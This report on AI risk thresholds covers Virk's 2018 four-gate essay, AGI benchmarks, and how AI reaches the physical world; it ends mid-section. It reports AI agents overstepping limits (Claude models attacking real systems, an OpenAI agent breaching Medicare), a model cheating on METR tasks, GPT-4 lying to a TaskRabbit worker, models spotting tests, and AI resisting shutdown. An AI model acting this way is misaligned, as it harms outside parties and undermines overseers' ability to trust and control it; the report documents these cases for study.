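# General-purpose capability and physical-world access as thresholds for concern about AI

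## The four gates proposed in 2018 and what a gate is

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a gate is a development that has to happen before some danger becomes possible, so its arrival is a reason for more concern or for action. People who think in gates judge danger in stages, by watching for these developments. This report covers two gates. General-purpose capability is the ability to do many kinds of task, including new ones, without being rebuilt for each one. Physical-world access is any channel through which an AI's outputs change physical things. The channel can be networked equipment, a person following the AI's instructions, a specialised machine or a robot.

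The pairing of these two thresholds comes from a popular essay rather than from research. *How Today’s Hot Buzzwords Could Lead to Tomorrow’s Nightmare*, also titled "The Road to Killer AI", appeared in 2018 on HackerNoon, a website for writing about technology. Its author is very probably Rizwan Virk, an entrepreneur, investor and writer. The writer mentions studying computer science at MIT, and Virk's biography at The Conversation lists MIT among his universities. The essay also links to a piece on the simulation hypothesis as "my article", and Virk's website, Zen Entrepreneur, lists that piece among his work.

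Virk started from Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings that AI might end the human race. As "purely an academic exercise", he asked what would have to change before a machine could kill or enslave humanity. He thought the AI of 2018 was badly suited to doing either, and that better AI alone would not be enough. But he worried that simultaneous advances in related technologies (robots, drones, blockchain, and the "internet of things" that puts processors into household objects) might make it possible sooner. Two of his four gates therefore concern machinery and networks more than intelligence.

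### The four gates

Gate 1 is general-purpose AI. Virk described two waves of AI research. In the first, programmers wrote rules by hand. In the second, they fed data to neural networks, programs whose internal connections change strength as the data pass through. He noted that although this method is generic, each network it produces does only the specific task it has learned, such as playing Go. A general-purpose AI would work in any application and would also learn, without supervision, things unrelated to its earlier training. His example was Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and he expected such an AI to need a third wave of methods that nobody had yet invented.

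Gate 2 is "AI which can easily interface with the physical world". Virk included in this the abilities to perceive surroundings through cameras and act on them, as well as access to weapons. He thought autonomous drones were closest to passing the gate, because pilots already flew military drones from the other side of the planet through something like a video game, and AI was getting better than people at video games. He wrote that the gate "naturally assumes some kind of robots", but the story he picked as closest to present technology was an *X-Files* episode in which an AI torments two people largely through the cars, refrigerators and delivery drones already around them. The episode fits the wider meaning of physical-world access better than his remark about robots does.

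Gate 3 is AI with no off switch. Virk's example was Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films, which had copied itself onto millions of ordinary computers by the time anyone tried to turn it off. He was interested in blockchain because it already worked a little like this. On a network such as Ethereum, many computers hold the same data and run the same code, so stopping a program means stopping every machine that runs it. He conceded that programs on Ethereum had little access to anything outside their virtual world. Still, he thought this might be the most important of the four gates, because while it stays shut, people can stop a hostile AI by unplugging it or destroying the hardware.

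Gate 4 is AI that is self-aware and prioritises its own survival, like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that resists when an astronaut tries to disconnect it. Virk found this gate hard to define. He settled on a program's awareness of itself as an entity separate from other software, from hardware and from the physical world, and complained that no test for it existed. He did not think the very limited self-awareness of his own program in an MIT programming contest should count. He had worked out how to make it destroy a rival in two instructions, which required it to keep track of where its own code sat in memory.

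### The dates

For three of the gates Virk said something about timing.

| Gate | What he said in 2018 about when it would open |
|---|---|
| 1. General-purpose AI | A "mini-version" perhaps in a few years; the full version possibly decades away |
| 2. Interface with the physical world | A few years, "or a decade at most"; access to weapons in "years, not decades" |
| 3. No off switch | No date |
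| 4. Self-awareness and survival | No firm date without a test; possibly decades |

The mini-version of Gate 1 was an AI trained on many tasks, with a further layer of training that taught it which of its specialised parts to use for each task.

Virk said the gates can open in any order, so their numbering is not a forecast. He never wrote that general-purpose capability is harder to reach than physical-world access. Readers who attribute that ranking to him are inferring it from his dates, which support it only for the full version of Gate 1. He expected both the mini-version of Gate 1 and Gate 2 within a few years.

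The dates also fit poorly with the definitions. By an open Gate 2, Virk meant machine vision and learning good enough to "recognize and make decisions about almost all aspects of the physical world". A machine that could do so would already have a great deal of general-purpose ability, so it is hard to see how it could arrive within a decade if general-purpose AI needed several. The two dates are compatible if Gate 2 requires much less understanding and means only a cruder connection to the physical world, such as a program that can operate a valve.

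### Narrow and general-purpose AI

Narrow AI is AI built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program is narrow however well it plays. The contrasting term is general-purpose AI, and its meaning has become fairly settled since 2018. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for AI that can do many different tasks, as opposed to AI "specialised for one specific function or domain". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also includes models that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks, and notes that a model can qualify even if it handles only one kind of data, such as text.

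This is a much lower bar than matching the android Data. The 2025 edition warns against confusing general-purpose AI with "artificial general intelligence", which usually means machines that match or exceed humans across most intellectual work, and says that several existing systems already counted as general-purpose. Gate 1 was therefore open by January 2025 at the latest under the reports' definition, but much more evidence is needed to claim that it is open under Virk's fuller definition, which includes unsupervised learning of unrelated things.

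An AI system can have broad capability or physical access without having both. A self-driving car moves a tonne or more of metal through streets full of people, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for general-purpose AI, excludes self-driving cars from its scope as narrow systems. A chatbot that only writes text to a screen has broad capability but no machinery of its own. Some systems have both properties. The 2026 safety report includes robot-control models such as Gemini Robotics among its examples of general-purpose AI, and the Singapore agenda includes robotic actions among the kinds of data that a general-purpose model may handle.

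The boundary of the label "general-purpose" is also imprecise. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules, which sounds like a specialised task, but the 2026 report counts it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of that type to various other tasks. A system that doesn't qualify as general-purpose may still be harmful. The 2025 edition calls narrow AI "highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective" and draws on evidence about it throughout.

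### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Virk called his gates "pre-requisites", meaning necessary conditions, and much of the later argument over gates depends on that logical claim. A necessary condition is one without which a thing cannot happen, while a sufficient condition guarantees that it will. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, begins with the example of air, which is necessary for human life. Air is not sufficient, because a person with plenty of air and no water will die within days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* names water as a necessary condition alongside oxygen.

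If a gate is a necessary condition for some disaster, the disaster cannot happen while the gate is closed. Opening the gate removes one obstacle and leaves the others in place. If AI could not do something without physical access, it does not follow that AI will do it once it has access, though people easily make this inference.

By Virk's account, all four gates must open for the disaster to happen, but their opening is not sufficient. He called the four only "a good minimal list" and said that other gates would also have to open along the way.

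### When to panic, and why superintelligence is not on the list

Virk nonetheless put the "time to panic" at the point where all four gates are open and somebody combines them. He reasoned that a shut gate either leaves people with a remedy or removes the threat. People can switch off or destroy a single robot that wants to survive, because Gate 3 is shut. They can't do that to software that has spread across millions of refrigerators, but without a drive to survive, the software has no reason of its own to fight anyone.

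Combination matters because the gates might open in different places. In the same year, a laboratory could have a broad AI, an army could have armed drones and a blockchain could have code that nobody can stop, without any single system having all these properties. In the HackerNoon essay, the last step therefore comes when someone "gets the bright idea to combine them". Combining them is effectively a further condition, and unlike the others it is a decision that people could refuse to take. Virk was not hopeful that they would. He thought that once the first three gates were open, it was only a matter of time before people gave AI values, and that survival might be among them. This is slightly at odds with his statement that the gates have no order.

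The point Virk chose is very late for an alarm, because panic would be of little use once nobody can switch off an AI that ranks its survival above human lives. His response for an earlier stage was milder: if technology starts to open the gates, "perhaps it's time to start heeding the warnings". He did not say how many gates would have to open first.

The four gates do not include superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond the human level, although most readers would expect them to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made it central to the discussion. Virk accepted that superintelligence would make the nightmare worse but doubted that it was necessary. He suggested that a very intelligent AI might see that killing everyone was against its interest, since somebody has to maintain the computer networks it runs on. A cruder machine bent on protecting itself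 might miss this. He compared it to sparring in martial arts, where an instructor had told him that a fourth-level black belt is a safer opponent than a new black belt, who can cause injury but has less control.

The argument justifies leaving superintelligence off a list of prerequisites, since that takes only one plausible disaster without it. It gives weaker support to the claim that more intelligence brings more restraint. The senior black belt holds back partly because he does not want to hurt his partner, and that wish did not come from his skill. The point about maintenance would no longer hold if machines learned to maintain themselves.

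Virk's other example of an unsophisticated killer poses a worse problem for the scheme. It was an AI built for drone strikes that "may only know how to deal with weapons", which makes it narrow AI. If it could bring about the nightmare, Gate 1 is not a prerequisite either. Gate 1 could still be a prerequisite for a particular outcome, such as the lasting conquest of humanity rather than a massacre, but then the scheme would need to name the danger each gate applies to. This one example can't settle whether catastrophe requires every gate to be open.

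### Three uses of a gate

Some of the confusion arises because "gate" can mean a prerequisite in an argument, a warning sign, or a checkpoint where a decision is due. Virk used the word in the first two senses without distinguishing them.

A gate is a prerequisite only if the danger is impossible without it, so one credible route around the gate is enough to show that it isn't one. Whether anyone could see the gate opening doesn't affect this test.

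Unlike a gate, a warning sign can be useful without being a prerequisite for anything. Smoke is a useful sign of fire even though some fires produce little of it. But a warning sign must be clear and appear early enough for people to respond, and for AI both conditions are in doubt. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay from the year before Virk's, argued that major technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists close to the work. One reader on the forum MetaFilter objected that AI had been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. Both may be right, which suggests that how near a technology feels is a poor guide to how near it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have more recently become more likely to tell a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed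 until after release.

A checkpoint is an agreement, made in advance, to do a particular thing when a gate opens, such as add safeguards or halt a release. According to the 2026 report, 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. The timing is hard because of what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Checkpoints are one way to handle this dilemma, because people decide what evidence will be enough before anyone has a stake in the answer.

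But a checkpoint is passed at a definite moment, and gates of this sort seldom are. Virk wrote that Gate 2 was opening "slowly year by year". Before anyone can act on such a gate, someone has to choose a threshold, meaning a stated, checkable level of some quantity or ability at which the gate counts as passed.

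## How to tell whether an AI is general-purpose

In his HackerNoon essay, Virk mainly identifies a general-purpose AI by two criteria, that it can be used in any application and that it can learn unrelated things unsupervised. He also suggests a third, that it has passed the Turing test. The first two can't serve as thresholds as they stand. Nobody can check that an AI works in every application, because the list of applications is endless, and Virk did not say how much an AI would have to learn or how quickly.

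The Turing test at least provides a procedure, in which a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a machine. Virk noticed that the test doesn't specify what counts as telling the difference, and it has also turned out to be too easy. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that the language models of 2023 already passed some versions, and that the test often measures how easily people are fooled. The paper argues that a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should rest on what a system can do, whether or not it thinks. Researchers who accept this still disagree about which abilities to count and how to combine them.

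### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing whether an AI can learn something new unaided. It is a set of abstract, turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. To measure efficiency, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it.

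When the ARC-AGI-3 test launched earlier in 2026, every leading model that the ARC Prize foundation tried scored below 1%, according to the trade publication R&D World. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels in one run and needed 51.7% fewer actions on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

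The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, but 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do the tasks with the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. The higher figure seems more useful for judging what an AI could do in the world, because people who deploy a model will normally give it the best tools they have.

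Even a score of 99.9% doesn't show that Astra meets Virk's condition. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It is also unclear how much of what Astra learns lasts. During the games, it invented a compact algebraic notation for tracking objects and planning moves. But the Chinese business site Huxiu objects in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) that the model discards such notation after use and cannot build on it in later tasks.

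### Breadth against performance

Morris and colleagues sort AI systems into a grid by generality and performance. A system is either "narrow", meaning it handles a clearly scoped set of tasks, or "general", meaning it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. On performance, a Level 1 ("Emerging") system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2 ("Competent") requires at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, Level 3 ("Expert") the 90th, and Level 4 ("Virtuoso") the 99th. A Level 5 ("Superhuman") system outperforms everyone. These levels are harder to reach than they sound because of the comparison group, which for English writing contains only people who are literate and fluent in English.

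A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals could write short essays and simple code at Level 2 but were still at Level 1 on most tasks, including mathematics. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them "Emerging AGI".

They did not require physical ability for AGI, although in their view a robot body makes a system more general. People can therefore judge Gate 1 without waiting for Gate 2.

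The grid's main problem is that it came without an agreed list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues conceded that nobody could classify systems unambiguously until one existed. Three years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that existing tests still did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. Astra therefore cannot be placed exactly on the grid. It is surely beyond Level 2 in mathematics, but rating it over "most tasks" requires human percentiles that most tests do not provide.

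The two-value axis for generality is also crude, because it would put an AI that can do all the work of one office in the same column as an AI that can do nearly everything. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this and, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), proposed five degrees of generality instead, based on the breadth of tasks that a system has mastered. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) still placed the systems of about 2024 at "Emerging".

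### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test results.

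The scheme divides each ability into narrower skills. For on-the-spot reasoning, for example, it awards four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding other people's mental states, and one each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. It specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. This guards against companies training their models on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals.

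| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

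The most interesting result is the zeros for long-term memory storage, including one for GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics. To score there, a model has to learn something new and remember it later, such as the name of a person it met yesterday or a format that a colleague explained earlier in the week.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide AI models' weak memory with workarounds, which the researchers call "capability contortions". For example, a model with a very large context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) can reread a whole project instead of remembering it. The researchers think this becomes expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

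The workarounds have improved since then. According to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes across context windows when it works in Codex, the company's coding tool, and can search earlier windows for details missing from its notes. If only capabilities count, as Morris and colleagues insist, a machine that reliably looks things up in its notes has much of what matters in long-term memory, though a strict psychologist might object that the model itself has learned nothing. It is unclear whether Astra records the right things, and whether it gets better at a job as a person does after a month. The paper has scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it can't resolve these doubts for the models of late 2026.

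Hendrycks and colleagues chose the ten equal weights and admit that others would be reasonable. Their examples are specific to English. The scheme also leaves out motor skills and touch, so, like the DeepMind grid, it does not assess Gate 2.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that works through many steps by itself, attempt each task six times. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

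$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success, $t$ is the time a human expert needs, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining term, $h$, is the 50% time horizon. On a task where $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives a success rate of one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

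In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By then, the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged collection of tasks as "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

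Metavert also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

Huxiu reports second-hand figures that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. If these are METR-style horizons, Huxiu is misreading them in the way METR warns against. Even so, someone who needs the work to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50% can hand over tasks only about a tenth as long.

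The time horizon is an incomplete test of generality because it measures depth in a few technical fields. A system that could only write software could have a very long time horizon. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.

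### Uneven ability

Researchers call the abilities of current AI "jagged" because the same system can be far above human level in one area and far below it in another. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. In OpenAI's release tables, it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, since one test may be harder than another. Astra's AutomationBench score was more than double that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the weak areas are improving quickly.

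AI agents are most clearly weak at long, open-ended work. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, wrote in January 2026 that they still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She thought this explained why they did worse on open-ended projects while surpassing human experts on one-shot tasks. She gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which could not run a vending machine at a profit.

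Huxiu describes a more recent case, a small San Francisco shop managed by an AI that lost $62,000 in its first four months. The loss itself proves little, since plenty of new shops lose money under human managers. It is more telling that the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. Each of those decisions is easy, but making them well for months requires remembering the earlier ones and noticing that the money is running out.

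An average can completely hide a weakness like this. In the invented example below, the pass mark on each test is 50, which represents the median skilled adult's performance.

| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 98 | 70 |
| Writing software | 92 | 70 |
| Learning on the job | 20 | 70 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |
| **Weakest score** | **20** | **70** |

Both systems average 70, comfortably above the pass mark. If a system must pass most tests, as in the wording of the DeepMind grid, A also qualifies because it passes two out of three, though Morris and colleagues separately call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. Only a rule based on the weakest ability separates the two systems. Under that rule, A fails because of its score of 20, and a higher mathematics score would not change the result.

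*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) turns the weakest-ability rule into a formal scheme. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use. A system's score for a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and the system reaches a level only if every family clears its own threshold:

$$\min_{f}\,(F_f - \theta_f) \ge 0$$

Here $F_f$ is the score for family $f$, and $\theta_f$ is that family's threshold at the level in question. The scheme also includes robustness requirements so that a small change to the tests can't undo the result.

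Hendrycks and colleagues use a sum, but they warn about the same problem. An AI that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. Their definition is stricter than the sum suggests, because only 100% counts as AGI and any gap keeps a system below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also reads the definition as requiring parity across the full profile, and concludes that the 2025 systems do not pass.

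Under the weakest-ability rule, one faulty or irrelevant test can keep a system from ever counting as general-purpose. A blind adult would score zero for visual processing, yet nobody would call that person a narrow intelligence. The rule is sensible for asking whether an AI could replace a person in any job, but it is a poor way to decide whether an AI is safe, because a system may do harm with its strongest abilities long before its weakest ones catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI able to engineer a pandemic or carry out cyberattacks on power grids could come before AGI.

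### Has AGI already arrived?

People have disagreed about how to tell whether an AI is general-purpose since at least 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that models such as GPT-4 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that the models' answers must also be reliably correct.

Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball similarly said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra disagreed, pointing to useful cognitive work that the model could not do. But she did not think the label was worth arguing about much. People interpret phrases like "virtually all" cognitive tasks very differently, and she tries to avoid the term AGI. She proposed watching instead for self-sufficient AI,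 meaning AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if no humans were left.

Her complaint looked stronger after the release of Astra in September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", although *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that the company made no official declaration. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he answered that the term had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

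People who mean different things by "AGI" can keep disagreeing about whether it has arrived, however capable the machines become. Huxiu is therefore wrong to infer from the disagreement that AGI has not arrived, on the grounds that a real arrival would end the argument.

But better definitions would not remove all of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and reviewed by people, found that experts still differ when they have the same definitions and information. People in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions about timelines and risk from the same data. Some of that must come from different guesses about how much the remaining weaknesses matter, which a test score won't settle.

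### The state of Gate 1 in December 2026

AI has reached Virk's "mini-version" of Gate 1, a system that switches between specialised parts. Astra goes well beyond it, because a single model proves theorems, writes software, operates a computer and works out the rules of games it has never seen.

His full version is harder to judge. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence of unaided learning within a session, at or above human efficiency, and Virk might reasonably have counted that in 2018. There is much less evidence of lasting learning, where an AI learns an unrelated job over several weeks and keeps improving at it. The zero for memory storage was the score of GPT-5, a 2025 model, and Cotra's list of weaknesses dates from January. Both are old for this field, so they are reasons to test the newest models for lasting learning, but they don't prove that those models lack it.

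The tests also become outdated quickly. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to 99.9% within months. A Gate 1 threshold based on one of these tests may therefore give very little warning before a model passes it. Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training instead of such scores. Waiting for agreement on the word "AGI" would be a mistake for anyone using the gate as a warning sign, because the abilities that could do damage are arriving at different times and some already exist.

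## How AI reaches the physical world

An AI model produces only data, such as text from a language model or a planned path from a self-driving system. Nothing moves until something else, such as a pump controller, a person, a car or a robot arm, turns that data into force. These converters differ so much in cost, safeguards and ways of failing that it makes more sense to treat each as a separate channel than to treat access to the physical world as a single threshold, as Virk did.

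Access is also different from competence. An AI has access to a channel if its outputs reach the converter, and it is competent if those outputs reliably produce the intended result. For example, a company can put a model in charge of a robot that the model controls badly. Virk's wording, AI that can "easily interface" with the physical world, covers both access and competence.

### Networked systems and equipment

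An AI acts over a network by sending the commands, clicks and typed text that a person at a keyboard would send. Developers used to build a separate connection for each program they wanted a model to use. Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that GPT-6 Astra instead works through browsers, spreadsheets, websites and desktop applications much as a person does. If a building manager can adjust the heating from a web page, a model with the manager's password can probably do it too.

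The last link between software and physical equipment is a controller, a small computer wired to motors, valves and switches. Narrow AI was already working this way in 2018, the year of Virk's essay, when DeepMind reported that its software was directly running the cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes the software read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, and the local control system checked them against safety limits before applying them. The energy savings averaged about 30%.

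Passwords, firewalls and keeping industrial equipment off the internet all limit this channel. Some machines also have physical interlocks that block dangerous commands no matter who sends them. In 2026, several incidents showed how AI agents behave when the digital barriers are weak or missing.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. There were seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

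Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

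Anthropic found that the models acted recklessly in these runs and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. It found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide anything. The models ran without the safeguards included in released versions. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

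Such incidents seem rare, since a search of some 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. They are also easy to miss. One of the four happened in January, but Anthropic identified it only in August because its first search had overlooked a set of transcripts.

In a similar case in June, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct implications as minor but warned that a breach elsewhere might have more serious ones.

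The known damage in all these cases was to data and accounts, and there is no sign that any machinery moved. Breaking into a company's database is not enough to run its pumps, which also takes knowledge of the plant and often access to a separate network. The incidents are better evidence about access than about physical control. Nobody at Anthropic decided to give Claude internet access, but the models got it anyway, so a rule that bars an AI from a system protects that system only as well as the configuration that enforces it.

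### People

An AI can also get a person to do physical work by sending them messages, and sometimes money. The person supplies hands, transport and common sense. People can carry out a wider range of physical tasks than any existing machine, and using them requires no progress in robotics.

In the most common form of this channel, someone asks a chatbot for practical help, for example with fixing a boiler, and follows the answer. This is so ordinary that it hardly looks like access, and the person stays in charge throughout, but the model's text has still led to a physical change.

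An AI takes more of the initiative when it hires people. In 2023 OpenAI described a test in which GPT-4, with some help from researchers, asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The group that later became METR ran the test. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

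An AI can also manage staff. The San Francisco shop that lost money under an AI manager had employees, so the AI didn't need a robot to run it. The AI had all the access a human manager has but used it badly.

Money and identity checks are practical limits on an AI's access to the physical world. In one incident, Mythos 5 couldn't find a way to pay for a phone number, but then found a free workaround. An AI also has trouble checking work it can't see, and may have to rely on the worker's report that the job is done.

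The other limit is that people can refuse, ask questions or call the police. This protects well against plainly harmful requests, but less well when the worker doesn't know that the client is an AI or sees only one harmless-looking part of a larger job. The TaskRabbit worker asked whether the client was a robot and accepted a lie in reply.

### Specialised machines

Driverless cars, drones and automated laboratories each do one kind of physical work. Driverless taxis are the best documented. Their software combines readings from cameras and other sensors, identifies nearby vehicles and people, predicts where they will go and plans a path. This path is the AI's output, which controllers convert into steering, braking and acceleration.

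Alphabet's taxi company Waymo had opened its service in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That month it gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to state data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Waymo's remote staff still help its cars. Hubbard's figures for the third quarter include 161,824 stops at which they assisted a vehicle, about 4 for every 100 rides, or one for every 200 miles. The cars also had 201 collisions in California that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact, however slight.

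Waymo says that over more than 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Even so, California barred the company from freeways on November 11 and called its operations there an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on a highway. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around police cars slowing traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides in every city.

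Waymo paused its robotaxis' freeway driving twice in 2026. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update after 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May. The cars started returning to freeways in late July, but the problem recurred.

The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Ordinary driving makes up most of the 270 million miles, so the average can look excellent even if the cars mishandle a rare situation. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from older miles. And a weakness in shared software affects every car that runs it, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so.

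Drones work similarly. The AI chooses a route or a target, and an autopilot turns that into motor speeds hundreds of times a second. Battery life, weather and payload limit what a drone can do. Losing the radio link stops a remotely piloted drone but not necessarily one that steers itself, which is a large part of why militaries are interested in autonomy. Stopping a drone in flight is also less safe than stopping a computer program, because the drone will fall if its motors stop.

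In an automated laboratory, an AI writes a list of experiments, and machines measure out the liquids, heat them and read the results. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for such a laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The model could revise its plan after each batch but could not restock supplies, and an automated laboratory can run only the procedures its machines were built for.

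A general-purpose model such as GPT-5 can order a Waymo car and choose its destination if it has an account with the taxi service. The model does not need to be able to drive the car, because the car's own software drives it.

### How a robot foundation model works

A general-purpose robot is a machine, often with arms and hands, that can do many physical jobs if the software is good enough. Engineers traditionally programmed each job separately. A robot foundation model replaces much of that programming with one large network trained on many tasks. The usual design is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

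Suppose the instruction is "put the cup on the shelf". The model goes through a loop:

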